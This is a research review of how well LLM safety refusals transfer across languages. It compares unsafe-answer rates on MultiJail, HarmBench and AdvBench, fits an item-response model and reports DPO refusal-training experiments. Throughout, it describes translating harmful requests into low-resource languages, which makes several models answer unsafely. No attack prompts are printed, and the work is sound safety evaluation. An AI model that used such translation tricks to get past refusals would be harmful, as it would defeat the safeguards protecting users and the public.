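The table's ChatGPT and GPT-4 columns come from MultiJail, and its GPT-4o and Llama columns come from HarmBench. The table leaves out the rates for MultiJail's medium tier because that tier contains no relative of English. Each MultiJail figure for Swahili and Javanese is an average across the two languages.

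| Tier | Language | Family | Word order | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | Indo-European | SVO | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| High | Italian | Indo-European | SVO | 2.9% | 2.5% | – | – |
| High | Spanish | Indo-European | SVO | – | – | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| High | German | Indo-European | SVO | – | – | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| High | Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | SVO | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 15.0% |
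| High | Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | SVO | 7.9% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Medium | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | VSO | – | – | 5.5% | 19.0% |
| Medium | Turkish | Turkic | SOV | – | – | 6.0% | 46.5% |
| Medium | Korean | Koreanic | SOV | – | – | 5.0% | 42.5% |
| Low | Bengali | Indo-European | SOV | 28.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 54.0% |
| Low | Telugu | Dravidian | SOV | – | – | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Low | Swahili | Niger-Congo | SVO | 8.3% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 45.0% |
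| Low | Javanese | Austronesian | SVO | 8.3% | 8.9% | – | – |

In the high-resource tier, ChatGPT was slightly less safe in Italian than in Chinese, and GPT-4 was slightly safer. Both were least safe in Vietnamese. In the low-resource tier, all four models were less safe in Bengali, which is related to English, than in the unrelated languages. The reverse would be expected if refusal training transferred better to related languages.

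Many of these differences are too small to interpret. GPT-4o gave 16 unsafe answers out of 200 in Bengali and 8 in Telugu. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n requests, is

SE = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

The 4-point difference between Bengali and Telugu has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.6. A benchmark would need about 550 requests per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4% and 8%. Across all ten languages, GPT-4o's rates ran from 3.0% to 8.0%. If its true rate were 5% in every language, chance alone would produce about that much variation (a chi-squared statistic of 7.4, where about 9 is expected). The test slightly overestimates the variation expected from chance, because it treats the answers as independent although every language received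 the same requests.

In MultiJail, the gap between Italian and Chinese is even smaller, at two answers out of 315 for ChatGPT and three for GPT-4. ChatGPT's 5-point gap between Italian and Vietnamese is nearly three standard errors and probably real, but for GPT-4 the same gap is only one and a half standard errors. ChatGPT's 20-point gap between Bengali and the other two low-resource languages is seven standard errors, too large to be chance.

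Translation errors can also matter when differences are this small. Zhang and colleagues, who reused MultiJail for their Stanford audit, had native speakers rate its Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. Of 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. In six cases a severe mistranslation probably made the request sound harmless, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Answering such a request is not a refusal failure. Three such errors in one language would raise its rate by about one point, as large as GPT-4's gap between Italian and Chinese.

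### The same comparison across six models

On plain HarmBench requests, Claude Sonnet 4 is the safest of the six models, GPT-4o is second, and Llama-3.1-8B is the least safe. The table below gives HarmBench rates for all six and omits English because it is the aligned language.

| Model | Spanish and German | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
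| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 12.0% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 3.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.0% | 12.5% | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| Average | 8.0% | 8.8% | 26.9% | 27.9% |

The unrelated languages had the higher rate in seven of the twelve comparisons, about what chance would produce. They were less safe by an average of about one percentage point in each tier. The gap between the high-resource and low-resource tiers averaged 19 points.

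AdvBench results are similar in the high tier. In the low tier they give more support to an effect of ancestry, since the average rate of unsafe answers was 17% in Bengali and 23% in Swahili and Telugu. But most of that gap comes from Qwen2.5-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of requests in Bengali and 31% in the other two languages. Without that model, the gap shrinks to 1.5 percentage points.

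This is weak evidence against a large effect of language family. Each tier has only two or three languages besides English, and the only relative of English in the low tier is Bengali, a distant one, so the comparison shows little about close relatives. Bengali also probably has more text than Swahili or Telugu. That could have made models safer in Bengali, hiding some other disadvantage, or it could have helped them write usable harmful answers. The researchers did not count incoherent answers as unsafe, and they had no native speaker to check the judgments in Swahili.

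Word order predicts transfer slightly better than language family does. None of the medium-tier languages is related to English, but Arabic puts the verb before its object, as English does, while Turkish and Korean put it after. All six models were at least as safe in Arabic as in Turkish and Korean on average, and Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe response rate was 19% in Arabic against an average of 44.5% in the other two. The pattern held on AdvBench too. It also fits ChatGPT's poor results in Bengali, which is verb-final, unlike Swahili and Javanese.

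The low tier of the newer benchmark doesn't confirm the medium-tier result. On HarmBench, the models were on average 5 points safer in Swahili than in the two verb-final languages, but on AdvBench they were 3 points less safe. The medium-tier result therefore depends on Arabic alone, which differs from Turkish and Korean in much besides verb position. Welo Data's null result for word order, from 78 languages, deserves more weight, although Welo Data may have missed a modest effect.

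### An exam model of refusal

A raw unsafe response rate mixes several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the requests may be hard to refuse in any language, or the language itself may make unsafe responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which testing experts use to score exams. In this theory, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the language models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one.

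The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | how reliably model j refuses in general |
| δⱼL | how much more or less reliably it refuses in language L |
| βᵢ | how hard request i is to refuse in English |
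| γL | how much harder requests in general are to refuse in language L |
| τᵢL | how much harder request i is in language L, beyond γL |
| αᵢ | how sharply request i separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and receives a request with β = 0 and α = 2. The bracket is then 1, and σ(2) gives an 88% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili, suppose that δ = −0.2, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. The bracket falls to 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, and the chance of a safe answer falls to 73%. (These values are invented.)

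Distance from English could affect three terms in the equation. If it made every model less safe, γ would be higher in more distant languages. If it affected only some developers' models, it would appear in δ. If it mattered only for some subjects, it would appear in τ. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these terms against a measure of distance, but their estimates show which terms account for the differences between languages.

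The data alone can't fully separate the equation's three terms. For example, adding the same amount to γ for Swahili and to every model's δ in Swahili leaves every probability unchanged. To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other requests have a small τ. The estimates were stable when they split the data in half, and the τ estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.90.

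They applied this to 16 commercial models from five developers, most of them at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 3,150 prompts ten times, giving about 1.9 million answers. Repetition matters because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and two people who graded a sample of 300 agreed with it on 93% to 97% of them.

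Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of languages in which the same requests were unusually hard to refuse. The strongest pattern was common to all nine languages. The second loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian, which have plenty of text, from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have little. Models' repeated answers were also least consistent in the last three languages. Both groupings follow resource level rather than ancestry, since Italian is unrelated to Chinese and Arabic, and Bengali is unrelated to Swahili and Javanese.

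Bengali did better than Swahili and Javanese on the share of requests that were unusually hard to refuse compared with English. But unrelated languages such as Korean and Thai fell in the same range as Bengali, so Bengali's relation to English probably doesn't explain its result.

### Models that are least safe in English

If refusal weakens with distance from English, models should be safest in English. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were safest in English in 2023, but 22 configurations in the Stanford audit were least safe in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Many of these configurations are the same model, since a model tested at four randomness settings counts four times. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English, about the same proportion as across all configurations.

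Grok gave unsafe answers to 35.2% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, its safest language. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its reversal involves small differences. Claude Sonnet 4 may show a similar reversal in the newer HarmBench results, with 12 unsafe answers out of 200 in English and three in Bengali.

A model may look safer in Bengali because it understands less, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort Grok's replies into genuine and confused ones. They counted a reply as confused if Grok said it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation or produced something unrelated to the request. Only 2.2% of replies were confused. Excluding them changed the unsafe response rate by less than one percentage point, and Grok remained 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in each low-resource language.

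This rules out gross but not partial misunderstanding. GPT-4.1-mini was told to class any reply that engaged with the content as genuine, so a vague or muddled answer in Javanese would have passed. Still, Zhang and colleagues read 300 answers from the configurations that were least safe in English and found detailed compliance in high-resource languages and short refusals in low-resource ones, and short refusals are poor evidence of confusion.

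Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal. One possibility is that MultiJail's requests work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, a benchmark built differently, where 22 of 53 configurations, including eight GPT ones, were least safe in English. But most of XSafety's requests also originated in English, so this evidence is limited. They also suggest, as speculation, that safety filters may react more readily to text in low-resource languages.

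### What the language alone can predict

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simple predictors could tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They fitted each predictor to a random 80% of the data and scored it on the rest by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

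| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.531 |
| All terms except τ | 0.888 |
| Request and language | 0.896 |
| All terms | 0.940 |

The first row sets an upper limit on how well distance can predict safe answers. Each language has a single distance from English, so a predictor that uses only distance can only rank the ten languages. The best possible ranking orders them by their actual rates of safe answers, which is what the language-only predictor uses. Apart from small errors in estimating those rates, no measure of distance can score above 0.531 on these pooled answers. The same limit applies to family, word order, script, resource level and any combination of them.

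An AUC of 0.531 is close to chance. Two equal-sized groups of languages would produce about that AUC if models gave unsafe answers to 9% of requests in one group and 11% in the other.

But this limit applies only when all the models are pooled. Suppose that one model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in English and 15% in Swahili, and a second model does the reverse. Each language then has a pooled rate of 10%, and the language-only predictor has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But within either model, language predicts unsafe answers with an AUC of 0.64. The Stanford estimates of δ contain this kind of cancellation, because Claude and GPT models were generally less safe outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer.

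Calculated from the ten 2025 HarmBench rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a predictor based only on the language would have an AUC of 0.74. One based only on resource tier would have an AUC of 0.71, and one based only on whether the language is Indo-European would have 0.59. Part of that last figure comes from resource tier, because three of the four Indo-European languages, including English, are in the high tier. Language matters a good deal in this model, and resource level explains most of the difference.

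Llama-3.1-8B is a small open model, and the Stanford audit covered only commercial models. The audit's low AUC is therefore weak evidence about small open models, where the gaps between languages tend to be much larger.

### Languages with very little text

Neither benchmark has a close match for languages far below Bengali or Swahili in resources. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) cover such languages in *Minionese*. They translated 385 AdvBench requests into 17 languages, sorted these and English into four tiers, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The lowest tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Guaraní, Javanese and Scottish Gaelic. Scottish Gaelic, a Celtic language, is distantly related to English, and the other four belong to unrelated families.

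Under plain translation, Llama's average unsafe rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the bottom two. Being related to English gave Scottish Gaelic no visible protection. Llama's unsafe rate was 98% in Scottish Gaelic, compared with 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu, which are unrelated to English. Qwen's rate was 90% in Scottish Gaelic and 75% in Yoruba, a gap of more than five standard errors in the opposite direction from what we would expect if relatedness to English helped.

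In the third tier, Llama gave unsafe answers to 15% of requests in Hindi, which is related to English, while Qwen and Aya gave them to 96% and 95% of requests in Swahili, which is unrelated. The gap may not be due to ancestry, because the figures come from different models. Hindi also has more text than Swahili, and Meta lists it among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, so Llama may have had safety training in Hindi.

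The very high rates depend on Ifebi and colleagues' decision to count every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as unsafe. Their coherence test mainly checked that the text was long enough and in an expected language, so a fluent but irrelevant reply in Yoruba would count as unsafe. Da Silva and Westphall, by contrast, scored useless answers the same as refusals.

The choice makes an enormous difference. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 36% of Swahili requests in the 2025 benchmark, whose judge had a separate category for invalid answers. In *Minionese* the rate was 96% for the same model and language, with 385 requests drawn from the same collection. The two teams also used different judges, and Ifebi and colleagues judged answers after translating them back into English, so the rule for irrelevant answers may not be the whole explanation. But a 60-point gap between two measurements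 of one language is larger than any gap between related and unrelated languages in the matched tables. Rates near 100% also leave no room for distance to show an effect. (Other researchers have compared Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have little text and come from two families, but by examining internal activations instead of counting answers.)

### Tests with human judges

Automatic judges graded most of the answers in these benchmarks, but *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) relied on human judgments. In this study, mentioned earlier for the two models' divergent results in Swahili, government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes did not disclose which results belong to which model. They ran the tests up to February 2025, so the models are old.

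The rate of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. French, the closest relative of English in the set, was about one point behind on average. On the main collection of 400 requests, both models gave acceptable answers more than 90% of the time in French. In Japanese, which also has plenty of text, human judges found 81 unacceptable answers (20%) from one model and 30 (7.5%) from the other. The first model was clearly less safe in Japanese than in French, and the second was about equally safe in both. Japanese differs from French in family, word order and script, so the first model's gap could come from any of these differences or from how much safety training each language received.

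The automatic judge caught only 41 of the first model's 81 unacceptable Japanese answers and 11 of the second's 30. Without the human judges, the first model's rate of unacceptable answers in Japanese would have been 10%, and most of its gap with French would have disappeared. The judge disagreed with humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in Swahili, Malay and Cantonese, so its errors were not always larger in distant languages. Errors this large could create or hide the small differences between related and unrelated languages in the matched tables, whose rates came from automatic judges.

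Farsi and Telugu would be the natural low-resource pair to compare, because both are verb-final and only Farsi is related to English. In 21 of 496 cases, models gave an unacceptable answer in Farsi where the English answer was acceptable. There is no matching count for Telugu, where the annotator found many replies so far off topic that they were harmless by default. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu requests in English.

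Vij and colleagues also give some support to the idea that closeness to a well-covered language matters more than closeness to English. Cantonese is unrelated to English but close to Mandarin. Both models replied in Mandarin to more than 40% of Cantonese requests, and unacceptable answers were about as common in Cantonese as in English. But the Cantonese tests covered only privacy and intellectual property, where the models were fairly safe anyway, and one model answered half of the requests in English. Malay is similarly close to Indonesian, and models sometimes drifted into Indonesian when replying. But the safeguards held less well in Malay than in English, and models sometimes gave harmful content after a warning.

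## Experiments that train safety in one language and test it in others

Some researchers do the safety training themselves to avoid the uncertainty about developers' safety data. They choose the training language and measure how much unsafe answers also decrease in other languages. However, the languages still differ in how much ordinary text the model was trained on.

Early work found little transfer of refusal. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) cites *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) as finding that training against malicious instructions transfers poorly to both low-resource languages and Chinese. The result for low-resource languages fits the data explanation, but the result for Chinese, which has plenty of text, fits the distance explanation better.

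### Refusal training in twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in twelve languages. The languages are Germanic (English and German), Romance (French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese), Slavic (Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian) and Baltic (Lithuanian and Latvian). Each training example consists of a request, a refusal and a harmful answer.

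The experiments started from public copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had altered so that they seldom refused. The altered 8B model gave unsafe answers to 59% of the test requests, and the altered 70B model to 68%. Refusals that appear after retraining should therefore come mostly from the new training.

The team retrained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For a request x with a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, training minimises

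−ln σ( β [ ln( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, 0.1 in this case. Before training, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 100 times more likely and the harmful answer 100 times less likely, the bracket is 9.2 and the loss falls to 0.34.

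The team trained each model on four sets of examples. The table gives average unsafe response rates for the six Germanic and Romance languages, which the team calls high-resource, and the six Slavic and Baltic languages, which it calls low-resource.

| Training set | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
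| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English alone is not enough, and that training on all twelve languages gives the lowest rates at both model sizes. Their figures support this for the 70B model. For the 8B model, however, training on all twelve languages gave the highest average of the four training sets (3.5%), and leaving out English gave the lowest (2.1%).

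The English set also has one-twelfth as many examples as the full set, so the 70B model's gains from the full set may come from more training as well as from more languages. Training on 34,668 English examples would separate the two effects, but the team didn't do this.

### What English-only training did in each language

English-only training is the best match for the question of distance from English. The table shows its results by language.

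| Language | Branch | 70B before | 70B after | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 81% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| German | Germanic | 50% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| French | Romance | 55% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Spanish | Romance | 76% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Portuguese | Romance | 74% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Italian | Romance | 67% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Polish | Slavic | 89% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Czech | Slavic | 70% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
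| Slovak | Slavic | 72% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Slovenian | Slavic | 73% | 19.8% | 2.1% |
| Lithuanian | Baltic | 50% | 8.2% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | Baltic | 57% | 7.5% | 6.2% |

Refusal training in English transferred to every language in the set, including those with little text, and most of its effect carried over. Even in Slovenian, the 70B model's worst language, the rate fell by almost three-quarters.

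The remaining differences don't match how closely each language is related to English. German belongs to the same branch as English, but the 70B model's rate in German was the same as its average in the four Romance languages (1.4%). The four Slavic languages are about equally distantly related to English, yet their rates ranged from 2.1% to 19.8%. The order of those rates fits the amount of text each language has on the web, which is greatest for Polish and least for Slovenian. The Baltic languages fit this pattern less well, because Latvian has no more text than Slovenian but a much lower rate.

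The team also gave the models a multiple-choice knowledge test that exists in eight of the eleven non-English languages. The 70B model as released scored from 62% in Lithuanian to 77% in Spanish. After English-only training, refusal tended to transfer better to languages that the model already knew better. The rank correlation between test scores and unsafe response rates is −0.69, just short of the 0.74 needed for significance with eight languages.

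The comparison between high-resource and low-resource languages has a confounder. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 to follow instructions in eight languages, the six that RefusEU calls high-resource plus Hindi and Thai. Meta may have trained refusal in the six high-resource languages, and the alteration may not have removed all of it. The altered 8B model gave unsafe answers to only 26% of requests in German, against 75% in English. Retraining in English could therefore have revived refusals the model had learned earlier in German, Spanish or French. The Slavic and Baltic languages were not among the eight, so they would not have had this advantage.

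Differences between languages may also come from the test itself. A model wrote the requests separately in each language, so the Latvian ones may be easier or harder to refuse than the Polish ones. The classifiers that judged the answers may also be less accurate in some languages. When a researcher read translations of 100 harmful training answers per language, 96 of the Polish ones looked dangerous, but only 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German ones. Those answers needed to be flagged by only one of two classifiers, while the test used a third to settle disagreements, so errors in the test are probably rarer. Krasnodębska and colleagues also give two different figures for Meta's released 8B model on the same Polish requests, 2% and 13%.

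All twelve languages are Indo-European and use the Latin script, and in most of them the verb normally comes before its object. The team included Chinese and Korean only in the knowledge test. RefusEU can therefore show whether refusal training transfers better between more closely related Indo-European languages, but not whether it transfers less well to unrelated languages or whether script or word order affects transfer.

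### Twelve models, each trained in one language

In the most useful part of the experiment, the team retrained the 8B model separately on each of twelve languages and tested every version in all twelve. The table summarizes the 144 results.

| Trained in | Unsafe in the same language | In the rest of its branch | In other branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| German | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
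| French | 1.1% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 18.0% | 22.4% |

In every row except French, the model was safer in its training language's close relatives than in other languages. This is weaker evidence that relatedness helps than it appears, because for ten of the twelve models the last column includes Lithuanian and Latvian, in which models did badly whatever language they were trained in. The columns also don't show that, for each of the twelve languages, the most effective training language other than itself was English or French. English training made the model safer in Polish (2.0%) than training in Czech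 (3.9%) or Polish itself (3.4%) did.

Transfer also depends on its direction. English training left an unsafe response rate of 6% in Latvian, while Latvian training left a rate of 35% in English. Distance can't explain this gap, because any measure of distance gives the same value in both directions. Something about the training language itself matters, perhaps how well the model knows it or how good its training examples are.

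### Whether relatives help one another

To isolate the effect of relatedness, we need to account for how well training in each language transfers overall and how difficult each test language is. For example, the model trained in Portuguese had an average rate of 12.1% across the other eleven languages. The eleven models trained in languages other than Spanish had an average rate of 8.4% when tested in Spanish. The average over all 132 pairs of different training and test languages was 10.3%. If the two effects simply add up, the expected rate for the Portuguese-trained model in Spanish is 12.1 + 8.4 − 10.3, or 10.2%. The actual rate was 2.1%, so Portuguese training helped Spanish far more than we would expect if the two languages were unrelated.

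| Trained in | Tested in | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Portuguese | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Portuguese | Spanish | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Czech | Slovak | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Slovak | Czech | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Polish | Czech | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Czech | Polish | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Lithuanian | Latvian | 23.3% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | Lithuanian | 25.7% | 18.0% |
| French | Italian | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Slovak | Slovenian | 11.3% | 17.1% |

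Across the 28 combinations within a branch, the actual rate averaged 1.6 points below the expected rate, and the two Baltic combinations account for about two-fifths of that gap. The average benefit among the Romance languages was only 0.3 points. The clearest gains are between languages so close that speakers of one can follow much of the other, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Czech and Slovak. French and Italian are less closely related, and training in French worked worse in Italian than in any other language, including Latvian.

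This modestly supports the hypothesis that a close, well-covered relative matters more than closeness to English. The support is limited because the team trained only one model per language. Retraining a model can give somewhat different results, and nobody knows how large that variation is here. The additive formula is also crude, since it can predict rates near zero for strong sources such as English.

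Krasnodębska and colleagues make a different argument for the effect of relatedness. Polish and Czech have similar unsafe response rates under the same training, as do Portuguese and Spanish, and they take this as a sign of effective transfer between relatives. The project page from NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, describes the rates of each pair as strongly correlated. The correlations are 0.94 for Polish and Czech and 0.97 for Portuguese and Spanish, but they are about as high for less closely related pairs, at 0.97 for Portuguese and Polish and 0.95 for Spanish and Polish. Weak source languages such as Latvian raise the rate in every language and strong ones such as English lower it, so the rates of any two languages tend to rise and fall together. The comparison with expected rates is better evidence that relatedness helps transfer.

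### Answers in the wrong language

The 8B results have another problem, because retraining often made the model reply in a different language from the request. It answered only 3% of Slovenian requests in Slovenian after training in French, compared with 76% after training in Italian. The table covers the six models trained in Germanic or Romance languages and averages their results over the four Slavic languages.

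| Trained in | Replies in the language of the request | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8% | 3.7% |
| French | 12% | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 37% | 7.2% |
| English | 46% | 2.5% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 84% | 13.1% |

Models that replied in the language of the request more often also gave unsafe replies more often (a correlation of 0.88, though from only six models). So training in French may not make refusal transfer better than training in Portuguese does. The model trained in French probably switched to English, where it refused more easily. Switching didn't always make replies safe. The models trained in Lithuanian and Latvian replied to Slavic requests in the language of the request only 7% and 20% of the time, respectively, but still gave unsafe answers to 16% and 25% of those requests.

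DPO itself may cause some of the language switching. The loss falls when the harmful answer becomes less likely, even if the refusal becomes no more likely. A small model trained on German pairs can make a harmful German answer less likely by writing less German. That would explain why the model trained in German answered German requests in German only 17% of the time, even though every refusal in its training data was in German.

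Replying in the wrong language affects the results for some pairs of related languages more than others. The models trained in Spanish and Portuguese each replied in the language of the request at least 94% of the time when tested in the other language, so the transfer between them is genuine. The model trained in Polish replied in Czech to only 26% of Czech requests, and the one trained in Czech replied in Polish to 24% of Polish requests, so language switching may partly explain the low rates between these two languages.

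Switching also explains an odd result in the English-only experiment. The more capable 70B model ended up less safe than the 8B model in the low-resource languages (9.1% against 3.3%). The 70B model replied in the right language almost every time, while the 8B model did so for only 47% of low-resource requests, so the 70B figures are the better guide to how well refusal itself transfers. But the team didn't train the 70B model on any single language except English, and nobody has tested whether training in one language makes a model of that size safer in related languages.

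### Reducing toxicity with English training alone

Researchers have tested predictors of transfer more directly for detoxification than for refusal. Detoxification is training that makes a model less likely to write insults, threats and similar text. The model only has to continue a text without becoming abusive, whereas refusal training teaches it to decline requests.

Li and colleagues trained six multilingual models with DPO on about 24,600 English pairs, each made up of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models provocative openings in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

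| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted fewer than 2% of their parameters to save computing power.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, the team looked for neurons in mGPT that make toxic words more likely, and found 36 out of 196,608. Many of them raised the probability of words with similar meanings in several languages at once, and they were active when the model processed provocative text in most of the 17 languages. When the researchers suppressed these neurons directly, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English training had reduced their activity in every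 language, which explains how the training could work without examples in the other languages.

Transfer was still uneven. Li and colleagues tested whether bilingual sentence retrieval could predict the differences. They recorded the model's internal activations for 200 provocative sentences and their translations. For each Korean sentence, for example, they found the English sentence with the most similar activations and checked whether it was the correct translation. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the results. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

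The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. With 16 languages besides English, the 95% interval for mGPT's correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

### Why retrieval accuracy can't settle the question

Retrieval accuracy measures whether a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. A model could represent two languages similarly because they resemble each other or because it was trained on a lot of text in both. Retrieval accuracy would then be a mediator, a step through which these causes affect transfer, and it should predict transfer equally well whichever cause produced it.

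As an invented example, suppose that retrieval accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with transfer, and that distance from English has a correlation of −0.7 with data volume. In one scenario only distance affects retrieval accuracy, and in the other only data volume does. In both, the correlation between the cause and retrieval accuracy is 0.8 in absolute value.

| Correlation with transfer | If distance is the cause | If data is the cause |
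|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Distance from English | −0.72 | −0.50 |
| Data volume | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The first row is the same whether distance or data is the cause, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't help. The other two rows differ, but with 16 languages the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.35 to 0.90, which includes 0.50. Adding retrieval accuracy to a regression with distance and data would make it harder to tell which is the cause, because retrieval accuracy would absorb the effect of whichever one was.

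Both causes seem to operate. Zhou and colleagues compared separately trained models and found that their representations were more similar when their languages had similar grammar, and also when the models had been trained on more text.

Li and colleagues also offer both similarity to English and the amount of training data as explanations. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, which they attribute to the script, word order, vocabulary and ancestry these languages share with English. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which differ from English but also had the fewest training tokens in mGPT.

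The two ends of the ranking suggest that distance from English and data volume each explain part of the results. At the low end, Czech did worse than Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, although it is related to English, uses the Latin script and normally has the same word order, while the other three are unrelated to English. Data volume explains this result. At the high end, Swedish did better than Russian and Chinese despite having far less text, which distance explains. The top seven languages are all Germanic or Romance, though, so they count as fewer than seven independent cases because of Galton's problem.

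### Six possible predictors, tested separately

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, compared possible causes of transfer between languages. They trained versions of Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in English to reduce either toxicity or stereotyping. They measured stereotyping with pairs of sentences that differ only in who they describe, counting how often a model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

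DPO reduced toxicity in all four models, while ordinary training on the non-toxic examples alone increased it. With DPO, the toxicity of the worst continuation, averaged over the non-English languages, fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in Aya 23 and from 0.54 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1.

For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between the change in a language and each of six properties of that language. The bias test covers eight languages besides English, and the toxicity test covers sixteen.

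| Property of the language | Change in bias | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English in family | not significant | not significant |
| Similarity to English in location | not significant | not significant |
| Similarity to English in syntax | not significant | not significant |
| Word pieces shared with English | significant in one model | low to moderate in Gemma 2 9B, not found in the others |
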